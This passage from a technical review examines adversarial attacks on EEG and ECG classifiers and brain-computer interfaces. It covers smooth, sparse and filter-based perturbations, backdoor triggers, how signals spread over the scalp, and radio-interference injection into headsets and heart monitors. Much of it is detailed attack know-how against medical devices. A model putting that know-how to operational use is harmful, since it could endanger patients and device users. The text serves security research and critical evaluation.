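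These measures can give different results for the same attacks. Yi, Ming and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Frequency Jointed Imperceptible Adversarial Attack to Brainprint Recognition with Deep Learning Models*, attacked networks that identify people from their EEG. One version of the attack changed the samples directly, and another changed the signal's wavelet components, which describe slow and fast activity separately. Against EEGNet, both succeeded about 94% of the time with nearly equal energy norms, 158 and 161. But the wavelet version had a 20% lower distance under dynamic time warping, which compares the shapes of two curves while allowing small shifts in time. Their "perception study" compares such figures and involved no human viewers.

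### What people noticed in heart recordings

The most direct tests of human detection used electrocardiograms rather than EEG. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) showed two clinicians 100 pairs of recordings, each with an original and a version altered by ordinary PGD. On average, the clinicians identified the altered version 95% of the time, compared with 62% when the perturbations were smoothed.

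Someone guessing would get 50 of 100 pairs right, give or take five. The two clinicians scored 59% and 65% on the smoothed set, so they could probably still see a difference, although the paper calls the recordings indistinguishable. The drop from 95% is still large. Both kinds of perturbation started from attacks with a peak limit.

Chen and colleagues asked 57 people recruited online which of two altered ECGs looked closer to the original. In 81% of comparisons, most raters chose the ECG whose attack minimised the variance of the steps between samples over the one whose attack minimised the energy norm. Three cardiologists then diagnosed a mixture of 48 original and altered recordings. They gave every altered recording the same diagnosis as its original and attributed the small disturbances to instrument noise.

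The cardiologists were asked to diagnose, so the result doesn't give a detection rate. It does suggest a more realistic standard for a clinic, where a reader may see a disturbance without suspecting an attack. ECG results may not apply to EEG, because a heartbeat repeats a familiar shape that makes oddities easier to spot, while EEG is much less regular.

### Building the limit into the attack

An attacker can add a *penalty* to the objective:

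$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(\delta).$$

Raising $\lambda$ makes the perturbation smoother and usually weaker. The penalty discourages roughness without forbidding it, so the attacker has to search for a suitable $\lambda$ and check the result. The loss in success rate can be small. In Chen and colleagues' white-box experiments, attacks using the smoothness penalty succeeded in at least 99.7% of cases for every pair of original and target classes, compared with at least 95% for those using the energy penalty. Computation time can matter more than this loss, since a version of dynamic time warping that works with gradients took 12 seconds per iteration, compared with 0.05 seconds for the variance of the steps.

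*Projection* guarantees that the perturbation stays within the limit. After each step, the attacker replaces the perturbation with the closest one in the allowed set, as PGD does when it clips values to $\epsilon$. However, projection can discard most of a step, or all of it if the gradient step is the jagged perturbation and the allowed set contains only frequencies below 40 Hz. For some sets, the closest allowed perturbation is also slow to compute.

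The third approach is to build the perturbation only from acceptable pieces, called a *smooth basis*:

$$\delta_c(t)=\sum_{k} a_{c,k}\,\varphi_k(t).$$

The attacker chooses the weights $a_{c,k}$, while the shapes $\varphi_k$, such as slow sine waves, stay fixed. Every resulting perturbation satisfies the constraint, but the attacker has fewer choices. Two seconds of one channel have 256 free samples. Using only a sine and a cosine at each of the 23 frequencies from 4 to 15 Hz in half-hertz steps leaves 46 weights.

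Han and colleagues used a similar method. They passed an adjustable signal through five bell-shaped averaging windows, added the average of the results to the ECG, and computed the gradient through the whole process. This produces a perturbation that still works after smoothing, whereas smoothing a finished attack would have cancelled much of it. The perturbation also stays within the peak limit, because a weighted average can't exceed the largest value in it. *Physically-Constrained Adversarial Attacks on Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2022) applied smooth attacks to EEGNet.

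Chen and colleagues similarly removed from the perturbation the frequencies that ECG devices filter out, namely those below 0.05 Hz and the mains frequencies of 50 and 60 Hz. The attack's average success rate was still above 97% for every pair of classes, even with random shifts in timing. Shortening the perturbation reduced success far more, usually causing a sharp fall as they cut it from 30 seconds towards 5.

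### SAGA: changing a few channels for a short time

Feng, Wang and Ding, in *SAGA*, limited where the perturbation could appear. Their attack has a mask for channels and a mask for time steps, and it can change a value only where both masks allow it. Each round of the attack has three steps:

1. Adjust the channel mask along the gradient, then keep only the largest entries, up to the allowed number.
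2. Do the same for the time mask.
3. Adjust the perturbation itself along the gradient, with both masks fixed.

In the main test, the masks let the attack change only 5% of channels at 5% of time steps, or 0.25% of the values. In the motor-imagery grid of 22 channels by 256 samples, that would be one channel for 12 samples, or about a tenth of a second.

The table gives accuracy in percent without an attack, under FGSM at randomly chosen positions, and under SAGA.

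| Data | EEGNet | DeepConvNet |
|---|---|---|
| Face perception | 94.1 / 70.6 / 0 | 85.3 / 61.8 / 0 |
| Motor imagery | 99.4 / 88.9 / 11.1 | 66.7 / 66.7 / 11.1 |
| Sights and sounds | 91.7 / 54.2 / 16.7 | 72.2 / 63.9 / 8.3 |

The paper reports an average accuracy drop of 77.02%, which is the mean of the six drops in percentage points. FGSM lowered accuracy by 17 points on average, and a multi-step version lowered it by about 20. Choosing which positions to perturb therefore mattered much more than taking extra steps. SAGA tended to choose a cluster of nearby channels and a few continuous stretches of time.

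The test sets look small, because all but one of the motor-imagery scores are multiples of one ninth, as they would be in a test on nine or eighteen trials. A map of the chosen channels has a scale in femtotesla, a unit of magnetic field, so the face data may be magnetic recordings rather than EEG.

Feng and colleagues measured perceptibility by the energy norm and by *distortion*, the perturbation's peak divided by the clean signal's peak. SAGA's energy norms were 0.7% to 19.5% lower than FGSM's across all six tests. They concluded from the norms alone that SAGA's perturbations are less noticeable, without testing whether human viewers or automatic detectors could notice them.

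In their results, sparser perturbations needed larger peaks. Reducing EEGNet's accuracy to 0% on the face data took a peak of 1.1% of the signal's peak when the perturbation could use 10% of channels and time steps, 4.8% at the 5% setting, and 42% at the 2% setting. A clinician might well see the last one as a spike, but the check in *Robin's Viewer* might still miss it, because such a brief disturbance has little effect on a correlation over four seconds.

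### A filter that mixes the channels

*Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* replaces the added signal with a filter, a fixed matrix of weights $W$. The filter turns the readings $x(t)$ from all channels at time $t$ into $Wx(t)$, so each output channel is a weighted sum of the input channels. The perturbation is $(W-I)x(t)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

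The filter solves both timing problems of a live attack because it needs only the current sample and doesn't have to start at a particular moment. However, the attacker needs control of the signal processing, for example through a tampered software update.

The researchers (Meng, Jiang and colleagues) found $W$ by gradient descent on

$$\min_W\ \mathbb{E}\big[-L_{\mathrm{CE}}(Wx,y)+\alpha\,\lVert Wx-x\rVert^2_{\mathrm{mean}}\big],$$

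where $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the decoder's loss and the second term is the mean squared change to the signal. They ran the search ten times with different values of $\alpha$, looking for the largest one that still pushed balanced accuracy on validation trials down to chance.

When EEGNet was trained and tested on the same person, the adversarial filter lowered its balanced accuracy from 66% to 25% on four-class motor imagery, from 81% to 48% on the P300, and from 74% to 50% on the error response. A random filter lowered it by at most one point, but the researchers didn't match the two filters for distortion, which weakens the comparison. The adversarial filters transferred well between models. One computed on ShallowCNN lowered EEGNet's motor-imagery score on new people from 48% to 26%.

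The backdoor version uses a random filter as its trigger. With 5% of training trials contaminated, the trigger made EEGNet assign 92% of error-response trials from new people to the attacker's class. The rate was only 46% when each decoder was trained on one person, which the researchers attribute to the smaller training sets.

The researchers describe the distortion as hard for human eyes or a computer program to detect, based on their own plots of three channels, average spectra over time and scalp maps. They magnified the differences in the plotted traces by a factor of five to make them visible. They did not test detection with human viewers or a program, so they rely on the mean squared change as a proxy for both.

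A check of the spectrum would probably miss the filter, since mixing channels can't create a frequency that none of them contained. Checking the relations between channels is more promising, because the filter changes them in the same way on every trial. A program that averaged over many trials might detect a change too small to see in one.

### Maps for diagnosing epilepsy

Some epilepsy software uses *brain electrical activity maps* (BEAMs), head-shaped pictures of how strong each rhythm is across the scalp. In *Perturbing BEAMs*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) attacked networks that read these maps. They used 7,016 five-second segments of data from 22 children with epilepsy, and half of the segments contained seizures.

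Each second, the software measures the strength of four rhythms at 22 electrodes and estimates the values between electrodes to make one map per rhythm, so five seconds of EEG give 20 maps. The attack applies FGSM to the maps and reads off the change at each electrode. It then strengthens or weakens the corresponding rhythm in the EEG to match and converts the result back into an ordinary trace.

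With a budget of 0.5, the accuracy of two convolutional networks fell from 92% to 12% and 9%. Accuracy fell less in two networks that also retained information from earlier seconds, from 93% to 53% and from 94% to 58%. Random noise with greater overall distortion left all four networks with accuracies between 79% and 84%. A change of 0.5 could be substantial where a rhythm is weak, although Yu and colleagues call the budget small because the largest value in the maps is 50.

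A second version uses an evolutionary search to choose a few electrodes and seconds to alter. It changed the most accurate network's predictions on 80% of segments, compared with 35% for the FGSM version. That gain depended on a step that spreads any excess over the budget across the other electrodes, so the stronger attack isn't really sparse. Without this step, the rate was 30%.

Neither version changed more than 3% of the predictions made by networks that read the raw EEG. When Yu and colleagues blended in a perturbation computed on those networks, the rate rose to as much as 64% with no increase in the average distortion of the EEG. A product that checks one kind of network against the other therefore gets some protection from the original attack but less from the blended one.

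The clean accuracies may be too high. Consecutive seizure segments overlap by two seconds, so a random split would put some of the same EEG in both the training and test sets.

Doctors read both traces and maps when they diagnose epilepsy, so whether a person would notice the change matters more here than in the other two designs. Yu and colleagues write that the eye can't distinguish the altered trace from the original, but they support this with example figures and a measure of root-mean-square distortion. No clinician took part. They also didn't run the altered EEG through any artefact filter or detector, which leaves open whether the attack would still work after ordinary preprocessing.

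## Modelling how a perturbation spreads over the scalp, and the tests on EEGNet

Even with limits on timing and visibility, a gradient attack can still set a separate value for every electrode, and a sparse attack such as SAGA does so on the few channels it changes. This is unrealistic because a false signal added at one place on a real head also reaches the electrodes nearby.

The cause is volume conduction, the spread of electrical activity through the head. Brain signals reach the scalp in the same way. *Review on solving the forward problem in EEG source analysis* (Hallez, Vanrumste and colleagues, 2007) explains that a single neuron's signal is too weak for scalp electrodes to detect. EEG comes from large groups of parallel neurons that are active together, so their voltages add up. In each group, current leaves the cells at one end, flows through the surrounding tissue and re-enters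 the cells at the other end, which changes the voltage at the scalp.

Papers disagree about how far a signal spreads over the scalp. *Ragu*, which describes a program for analysing EEG, states that even a point-like source extends across the entire scalp, so most electrodes pick it up. According to *From Coherence to Multivariate Causal Estimators of EEG Connectivity*, the field of a layer of such sources falls practically to zero at about 7 cm. Part of the disagreement is probably over what counts as zero. If 2% of a false signal reaches an electrode, it hardly matters when the signal is 5 µV, but it does when the signal is 500 µV.

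At EEG frequencies, tissue behaves like a resistor, and Hallez and colleagues conclude that a source affects every electrode at the same instant. Each electrode therefore receives a scaled copy of the source's waveform. In the motor-imagery trial of 22 channels by 256 samples, an attacker who can set every channel independently chooses 5,632 numbers, while an attacker with one source chooses 256, and the head determines how strongly they appear on each channel.

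### The mixing matrix

EEG researchers describe this spread with a table of weights called the lead field. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *The Statistics of EEG Unipolar References*, write it as

$$\varphi = K j,$$

where $j$ lists the strengths of the sources in the brain, $\varphi$ lists the voltages at the electrodes relative to a point infinitely far away, and $K$ is the lead field.

A false signal can be described in the same way. Let $d$ be the perturbation across the electrodes at one moment and $u$ the attacker's source signals at that moment. Then

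$$d = A u,\qquad d_c=\sum_k A_{ck}\,u_k,$$

where the mixing matrix $A$ has a row for each electrode and a column for each source. In an ordinary digital attack, $A$ is the identity matrix: each electrode has its own source, and nothing spreads.

To attack through the scalp, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the sources instead of the electrodes. Source $k$ changes electrode $c$ by $A_{ck}$ per unit of strength, so by the chain rule

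$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_k}=\sum_c A_{ck}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial d_c},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \nabla_u L=A^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla_d L.$$

Each source's gradient is thus a weighted sum of the gradients at the electrodes it reaches. If two neighbouring electrodes would have to move in opposite directions to raise the loss, their contributions largely cancel. PGD then works as before, except that it adjusts the sources:

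$$u^{k+1}=\Pi_s\!\left(u^k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(A^{\mathsf T}\nabla_d L\big)\right),$$

where $k$ now counts the steps and $\Pi_s$ keeps every source within a maximum strength $s$. Since the spread has no delay, the same $A$ applies at every time sample. The method also combines easily with a smooth basis. A single source built from the 46 sine and cosine waves between 4 and 15 Hz has only 46 adjustable weights.

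### What the reference removes

An EEG channel records a difference between voltages, so the tester also has to include the reference. Hu and colleagues show that the usual references all have the form

$$T=I-\mathbf{1}f^{\mathsf T},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones and $f$ holds weights that add up to 1. For a single reference electrode, $f$ has a 1 at that electrode and zeros elsewhere. For the average reference, which subtracts the mean of all $C$ electrodes, every weight is $1/C$. The perturbation that reaches the decoder is $TAu$, and the gradient for the sources becomes $A^{\mathsf T}T^{\mathsf T}g$, where $g$ is the gradient at the decoder's input.

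Multiplying $T$ by a column of ones gives zero, so a signal that is equal at every electrode disappears. Hu and colleagues prove that this is the only pattern lost. They also prove that these references have "no memory", meaning that applying one reference and then another gives the same result as applying only the second. A tester therefore needs to know only the last reference applied before the decoder.

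The last reference applied to the EEG can determine whether an attack works. For example, an average reference removes the backdoor pulses. *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* acknowledges that its main tests left out re-referencing, which might affect the results.

### An illustration with three electrodes

The numbers in this example are invented. Three electrodes sit in a row, with a possible source at each. A source appears at full strength at its own electrode, at half strength one place away and at a quarter of its strength two places away. The mixing matrix and the gradient of the loss are

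$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0.25\\0.5&1&0.5\\0.25&0.5&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad g=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

For small changes, the loss rises by the sum of each electrode's change times its gradient. We call this rise the gain. If no electrode may change by more than 1, an attacker who can set each electrode freely chooses (1, −1, 1), for a gain of 3.

The gradient with respect to the sources is $A^{\mathsf T}g = (0.75, 0, 0.75)$. A single source of size 1 therefore gains at most 0.75, at either end. A source in the middle gains nothing, because its half-strength copies at the electrodes on either side cancel its effect at the middle electrode.

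To produce the free pattern after mixing, an attacker needs sources of 2, −3 and 2. At the first electrode, these add up to 2 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 1. The table shows the cases in between, still with a limit of 1 at each electrode.

| Sources available | Maximum strength | Source signals | Change at the electrodes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Both ends | 1 | 0.8, 0, 0.8 | 1, 0.8, 1 | 1.2 |
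| All three | 1 | 1, −1, 1 | 0.75, 0, 0.75 | 1.5 |
| All three | 2 | 1.6, −2, 1.6 | 1, −0.4, 1 | 2.4 |
| All three | 3 | 2, −3, 2 | 1, −1, 1 | 3 |

The middle source raises the loss only indirectly, by cancelling the spillover from the end sources so that they can grow without exceeding the limit at the electrodes.

With enough strong sources, then, the attacker can produce any of the voltage patterns that the mixing had ruled out. In principle, the same is true of a real head. Hu and colleagues note that the brain has far more sources than a cap has electrodes and that the lead field's rows are independent, so some combination of sources can produce any pattern of voltages. *Which Reference Should We Use for EEG and ERP practice?* similarly states that a closed layer of sources around the real ones could generate any distribution of voltage on the surface. The scalp therefore limits an attacker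 only if the number, positions or strength of the sources are also limited, and a paper's description of a "scalp-constrained" attack is incomplete without those limits.

Mixing weakens some patterns more than others. The matrix above shrinks a left-right pattern (1, 0, −1) to 75% of its size, and a roughly alternating pattern (1, −1.7, 1) to 41%. Mixing therefore protects best against attacks that need the signals at neighbouring electrodes to change in opposite directions. It protects motor imagery decoders less, because they rely on left-right differences.

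If the decoder in the example subtracts the average of the three channels as a reference, the gradient for the sources becomes (0.17, −0.67, 0.17). The best position for a single source moves from the ends to the middle, where a source gained nothing before. A tester who leaves out the reference would put the source in the wrong place and conclude that the decoder is safer than it is.

Computing a free perturbation and blurring it afterwards can also underestimate the attack, so the optimisation has to include the mixing from the start. Suppose the gradient at the electrodes is (1, −0.5, 1) and each source can have a strength of up to 1, with no separate limit at the electrodes. Using the free pattern's signs for the sources, (1, −1, 1), gains 1.5. But if the gradient for the sources, after accounting for mixing, is (1, 0.5, 1), the middle source should be positive, and (1, 1, 1) gains 2.5.

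### What this means for EEGNet and for small headsets

Mixing also lowers the limit on how far a perturbation can shift EEGNet's spatial filters, which was about $4.7\,\epsilon$ for a free attack on 22 electrodes. Suppose instead that a single source reaches one electrode at strength $\epsilon$, four at half of that, eight at a quarter and the other nine at an eighth. The most it can shift any filter is then

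$$\epsilon\sqrt{1+4(0.5)^2+8(0.25)^2+9(0.125)^2}\approx 1.6\,\epsilon,$$

about a third of the free attack's effect. Even this requires a filter whose weights happen to match the way the source spreads. A filter that compares neighbouring electrodes would respond less.

The spread matters less on the many wearables that have only a few, widely spaced electrodes. If the electrodes in the example were twice as far apart, the weights would be 1, 0.25 and 0.06, and sources of 1.33, −1.67 and 1.33 would be enough to produce the free pattern. Volume conduction may therefore give a four-electrode headband little protection. But the attacker still needs a separate source near each electrode, which is hard to arrange without touching the headband.

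### Distance-based weights or a full head model

The quickest way to fill in the mixing matrix is to assume that the signal weakens with distance. *Differential recordings of local field potential* derives the simplest rule. In a uniform medium of conductivity $\sigma$, a current $I$ that spreads out from one point produces, at distance $r$, a voltage of

$$V(r)=\frac{I}{4\pi\sigma r}.$$

The tester needs only the positions of the sources and electrodes, but the result depends heavily on the assumed source depth. With three electrodes in a line, 3 cm apart, and a source 1 cm below the first electrode, the relative weights are 1, 0.32 and 0.16. If the source is 3 cm deep, they are 1, 0.71 and 0.45. The formula also ignores the return current. When current enters and leaves at two nearby points, the voltage falls off faster, roughly with the square of the distance.

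A full head model includes the different tissues. Hallez and colleagues describe a version with three nested spheres, which has an exact formula, and more realistic versions built from medical scans, which need numerical methods. The boundary element method works with the surfaces between tissues. Other methods divide the whole volume into small pieces and can have more than a million unknowns, but they can handle tissue that conducts better in one direction than another, such as the skull and the brain's white matter.

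A more detailed head model doesn't remove the uncertainty. According to *From EEG Source Localization to Brain Network Analysis*, the lead field depends on the shape of the head, the conductivity of its tissues and the positions of the electrodes. A scan provides the shape, but Hallez and colleagues describe measuring conductivity in living people as an open problem. *Structure-Preserving Correction Learning for Sparse Bayesian Inference in Brain Source Imaging* (2026) allows for this uncertainty by testing its method on data simulated with altered conductivities.

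A more basic problem with borrowing a head model from brain research is that its sources are inside the brain. *Forward Field Computation with OpenMEEG* describes a program that assumes no current crosses the scalp. This assumption suits brain activity, because air hardly conducts, but an attacker who drives current through the skin violates it. That current can spread through the scalp without first crossing the skull, which conducts poorly. The weights for a brain source are therefore wrong for this attack, however detailed the head model is.

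Hallez and colleagues describe a shortcut called reciprocity that comes closer to what an attack model needs. To find how strongly a brain source appears at a pair of electrodes, the software simulates a current between the electrodes and computes the resulting field inside the brain. In a model of the whole head, the same calculation also gives the voltage everywhere else on the scalp.

For an attack at the skin, a crude model that places the source on the skin may be more useful than a precise one that places it in the cortex. Neither model applies to interference that the electrode leads pick up from the air, because the weights then depend on the length and position of the leads.

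### The study of EEGNet in a wearable BMI

*Physically-Constrained Adversarial Attacks on Brain-Machine Interfaces* (Wang, Siller Quintanilla and colleagues, 2022) proposes methods for making perturbations natural and imperceptible, and for realistically modelling how signals propagate over the scalp. Its abstract describes the work as the first to analyse and model attacks on deep-learning BMIs under physical constraints. The paper tests the attacks on the version of EEGNet embedded in a real wearable BMI and reports a success rate of more than 50%.

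The study began as a student project, listed under Siller Quintanilla's name on Wang's *Students* page. A 2021 version was titled *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Brain-Computer Interfaces*. The 2022 version appeared at a NeurIPS workshop on trustworthy machine learning, according to ETH Zurich's *Xiaying Wang* page.

The abstract gives the aim and one main numerical result. It doesn't specify the recordings, the wearable, the perturbation budget, the type of propagation model or the smoothing method. The same laboratory developed BioWolf, an eight-channel board that Wang and colleagues use in their wearable systems, but this study may concern a different device.

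Most later work has returned to free attacks. Cong and colleagues reviewed the field in August 2026 and grouped this study with SAGA and the attack on brain maps as "more structured and practically motivated" perturbations, but their own attack sets every channel separately.

### How much the 50% figure shows

The success rate above 50% may not describe the scalp-constrained attack. The abstract attributes it to "adversarial attacks" in general, and the study included both imperceptible attacks and a model of propagation. That rate would be unsurprising for a smooth perturbation that sets each electrode freely, but it would be a serious finding for a perturbation from one source at one place on the head.

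An attack's success rate also depends on which trials are counted. Zhang and Wu's EEGNet misclassifies about 55% of motor imagery trials from new people without any attack, so if every wrong answer counted as a success, an attack that did nothing would score the same 55%.

If the rate instead covers only trials that the decoder first classified correctly, a decoder reduced to guessing would get half of them wrong with two classes and three-quarters wrong with four. A rate just above 50% could therefore mean that the perturbation merely masked the brain's signal.

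Zhang and Wu's white-box attack overturned more than three-quarters of EEGNet's correct motor-imagery answers. The gap between that and "more than 50%" can't be taken as a measure of the scalp's protection, because the data, budgets and definitions may all differ. Measuring that protection would require testing an unconstrained attack and a constrained one on the same decoder, with the same trials and the same peak amplitude at the electrodes.

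The study supports a fairly modest conclusion, that EEGNet in a form meant for wearable use remains vulnerable to at least some of the attacks designed for the study. Its bigger contribution may be its research question, since most other attacks on EEG decoders don't account for how the head affects a perturbation.

### Differences between heads, and headsets that slip

An attacker rarely knows the victim's exact mixing matrix. Even if the attacker models the right head, the electrodes may be in the wrong place. *Analysis of Relation between Brainwave Activity and Reaction Time of Short-Haul Pilots* reports that the electrodes of an Emotiv EPOC+ headset didn't always sit at their intended positions, because the headset allows little adjustment and people's heads vary in size and shape.

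The three-electrode example shows why this matters most for the strongest attacks. Suppose the attacker prepares the sources 2, −3 and 2, and the headset then slides along the row by a fifth of the distance between electrodes. If the weights still halve with each full step, the gain falls from 3 to about 2.1. A single source at one end starts with a smaller gain but loses a smaller share of it, falling from 0.75 to 0.65 or 0.58, depending on which way the headset slides. The three-source attack relies on large signals cancelling each other precisely, so small errors in the weights reduce its gain more.

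Poor contact has a related effect. If each electrode passes on only a fraction of the voltage beneath it, the tester can put those fractions in a diagonal matrix $H$ and write the perturbation as $THAu$. The average reference normally removes a signal of 1 at all three electrodes. If the third electrode passes on only 90% of it, the average reference leaves 0.03, 0.03 and −0.07, which the decoder can respond to. Real amplifiers usually lose much less than 10%, but the false signal may be much larger than the EEG.

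A test that designs and evaluates the perturbation with the same mixing matrix misses all of this variation. Researchers who locate brain sources call it an "inverse crime" to test a method on data generated by the model it assumes. *Structure-Preserving Correction Learning for Sparse Bayesian Inference in Brain Source Imaging* alters the conductivities and also switches to an electrode cap whose lead field the network didn't encounter in training. *Decoupling Time and Space* (2026) addresses the variation during training by choosing a lead field from a pool of different people's heads for each simulated recording. It uses a standard template head for a fifth of the recordings.

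The same idea works for attacks. A tester can design the sources to work on average over many plausible heads and electrode positions:

$$\max_{U}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[L(x+TAU,\,y)\big],$$

where $U$ holds the source signals for the whole trial. This is the counterpart of averaging over random delays. It should steer the search away from fragile patterns like 2, −3, 2 and towards ones that survive a slipped headset.

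Recalibration also changes the decoder. ETH Zurich's list of Wang's papers includes a 2024 paper on a headband that retrains its decoder in as little as 1.6 minutes when the user asks.

### A fairer test of the scalp's effect

A tester with an EEGNet decoder and a set of recordings could measure how much protection the scalp gives:

1. Compute mixing matrices for a range of heads, conductivities, electrode positions and contact qualities, and apply the decoder's final reference to each.
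2. Choose where the sources can be and how strong they can get, based on the threat statement.
3. Design the source signals on some of the matrices, using recordings from people who won't be in the test.
4. Measure the success rate on the remaining matrices and people, counting only trials that the decoder first classified correctly.
5. Repeat the test with random waveforms from the same sources, and with a free attack that has the same peak at the electrodes.

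Plotting the attack's success rate against the number and strength of the sources would be more useful than reporting a single rate, because an attacker who controls one electrode and one who has tampered with the whole cap are at different points on the curve.

All of this is still simulation. The abstract by Wang, Siller Quintanilla and colleagues also describes modelled propagation and mentions no signal sent into a headset, whereas Hossen, Tu and Hei injected signals into EEG recordings non-invasively. Researchers can also measure the mixing matrix instead of deriving it from a formula, by applying a known signal at one point on a conductive model of a head, recording it at every electrode and getting the weights from the recordings.

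## Experiments that inject signals through hardware or the senses

A few researchers have sent false signals into real recording equipment, or changed what a headset user sees, instead of adding numbers to a stored recording. These signals have to pass through wires, amplifiers and filters, or through the user's brain, so the experiments test effects that researchers have to assume in a simulation. Most of the experiments used simple signals not designed against a particular decoder.

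### How interference becomes a false brain wave

Any wire picks up small voltages from the electromagnetic fields around it, an effect called electromagnetic interference. *Ghost Talk* (Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues, 2013) showed that an attacker can use weak interference to plant false readings in a sensor. Weak interference rarely affects digital circuits, because it amounts to a few millivolts and a chip that runs on 2 volts reads anything above 1 volt as a "1". Many analogue sensors, however, measure signals of only a few millivolts, and EEG signals are at least ten times weaker.

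Circuits respond poorly to radio waves at the low frequencies of heartbeats and brain rhythms, so injecting such waves directly takes a lot of power. Circuits pick up much higher frequencies more easily, but the sensor's filters should remove them. The attacker therefore varies the strength of a high-frequency wave in step with a low-frequency signal $m(t)$, as AM radio does with speech, and the victim's amplifier recovers $m(t)$ as an unintended side effect.

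The recovery happens because no amplifier is perfectly linear. Besides multiplying its input by a gain $A$, it adds a small amount of the input squared:

$$v_{\text{out}}=A\,v_{\text{in}}+B\,v_{\text{in}}^2 .$$

If the wire picks up a fast wave $\big(1+m(t)\big)\cos(2\pi f_c t)$, the first term contains only fast components. Squaring the wave makes it positive throughout, so it no longer averages out to zero. Once a filter has removed everything fast, what remains is

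$$\frac{B}{2}\big(1+m(t)\big)^2=\frac{B}{2}+B\,m(t)+\frac{B}{2}\,m(t)^2 .$$

The constant $B/2$ is harmless in a device that removes steady offsets. The term $B\,m(t)$ is the false signal, now at the same frequencies as the real one, so an ordinary filter can't separate them. The last term is distortion, which includes a 20 Hz tone a quarter as large as the false signal if $m(t)$ is a 10 Hz tone that varies between −1 and 1.

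With this method, Foo Kune and colleagues made microphones one to two metres away register speech and music that nobody had played. Heart monitors filtered out the high-frequency waves, so the researchers used low-frequency ones. They connected an electrocardiogram machine to a simulator set to ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers without pumping. During the attack, the machine reported a steady pulse of 66 beats per minute. The machine was an easy target because the researchers had left two of its leads unattached, within 5 cm of the antenna.

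In *Ghost Talk*, signals injected from one to two metres away in open air also made implanted cardiac devices withhold pacing and deliver shocks. In a bath of salt water, which resembles the human body more closely, the range dropped to under 5 cm. That drop may not apply to a wearable, because a headset's leads are outside the body. The paper lists EEG among the sensor types that devices rely on, but its experiments used only microphones and heart devices.

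The attacker in *Ghost Talk* tries to replace the real signal with a much larger injected signal $m(t)$, whereas an adversarial perturbation has to stay small. Later EEG experiments mostly follow the *Ghost Talk* approach.

### Six seizure detectors and a watermelon

Hossen, Tu and Hei (2023), in *A First Look at the Security of EEG-based Systems and Intelligent Algorithms*, put an electrode cap on a watermelon, whose surface conducts electricity somewhat like a scalp. From about a metre away, they transmitted a 10 Hz tone, a 10 Hz square wave, and random noise limited to the theta band (4–7 Hz) into the cap and its open-source recording board. All three signals appeared in the recording. The tone arrived with extra frequencies, as the amplifier's equation predicts.

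The researchers then tested six seizure detectors on a public set of 500 EEG segments, 100 of which contain seizures. They trained the detectors on 375 segments and kept the other 125 for testing. They rescaled the interference recorded from the watermelon to a range comparable to the EEG's, added it to the test segments, and applied the usual filter. The table gives each detector's accuracy in percent.

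| Detector | Clean | 10 Hz tone | 10 Hz square wave | Theta noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.2 | 47.2 | 50.4 | 67.2 |
| Support vector machine | 99.2 | 28.8 | 24.0 | 27.2 |
| Decision tree | 97.6 | 88.0 | 81.6 | 61.6 |
| Random forest | 99.2 | 83.2 | 76.0 | 20.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 96.8 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 27.2 |
| Convolutional network | 99.2 | 36.8 | 25.6 | 20.0 |

Seizures make up 20% of the test segments, so a detector that labels every segment a seizure has an accuracy of 20%. The network did this under theta noise. Based on its accuracy and the precision figures that Hossen and colleagues report, the network caught all 25 seizures in every condition, but its false alarms on the 100 seizure-free segments rose from one before the attack to 79 under the tone, 93 under the square wave and 100 under theta noise.

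The experiment therefore shows an attack that floods staff with false alarms. It provides much less evidence about the more dangerous attack, in which a patient has a seizure and the alarm stays silent. Hossen and colleagues write that their attacks could cause missed seizures, but the reported effects are modest. In the worst case, the decision tree missed nine of 25 seizures under a 40 Hz tone, compared with one on clean data. The results don't show whether an attacker could design a wave that reliably turns "seizure" into "no seizure".

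The study's main limitation is that it rescaled the interference, so the detectors never received a signal that had come through the hardware at its natural strength along with real EEG. It is unknown whether interference from a metre away would have been strong enough, or so strong that it overloaded the amplifier. The rescaled interference was also in roughly the same range as the EEG, many times larger than the optimised templates used against spellers.

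The study also lacks a software control. Randomly generated theta noise of the same size, added in software, might have fooled the detectors just as often. The watermelon experiment shows that such noise can enter through the electrodes and leads, but the accuracy figures mainly reflect how badly these detectors handle slow noise of that size.

Hossen and colleagues call their attack "model-agnostic", meaning that it works without knowledge of the detector. An attacker can transmit the signal without that knowledge, but its effect varies widely between detectors. Noise in the alpha band reduced the network's accuracy to 21.6% and left the support vector machine's at 97.6%, while noise in the faster beta band left the network's at 86.4% and reduced the support vector machine's to 20%. A 40 Hz tone had no effect on the network's accuracy. An attacker who didn't know which detector a hospital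 used could easily choose a signal that had no effect.

### Taking over a working interface

Armengol-Urpi and colleagues went further in *Brain-Hack*, which appeared four months later, by attacking BMIs in operation. They sent amplitude-modulated radio signals into three EEG systems: a research system from Neuroelectrics, an open-source OpenBCI system and a consumer Muse headset. They made a keyboard speller type any character they wanted, crashed a brain-controlled drone, and made a meditation app report false meditative states.

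The attacker needed no access to the software or the EEG data. Bagley and colleagues write that the attack worked from about three metres away and through walls, and that a strong enough signal could completely override the user's EEG. According to Xu, a Harvard student who described the work for general readers, the effect weakened with distance and obstructions. The abstract of *Brain-Hack* states that the attack succeeded in each case but doesn't give the number of attempts or people. This shows that the attack is possible, but not how reliable it is.

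These results remove two doubts left by the watermelon experiment. The false signal changed what a working interface did without being rescaled first, and it got into equipment from three makers at different levels of quality. *Ghost Talk* had found an electrocardiogram machine whose filters kept modulated signals out, so other EEG devices may resist them too, and a tester has to try the particular headset to find out.

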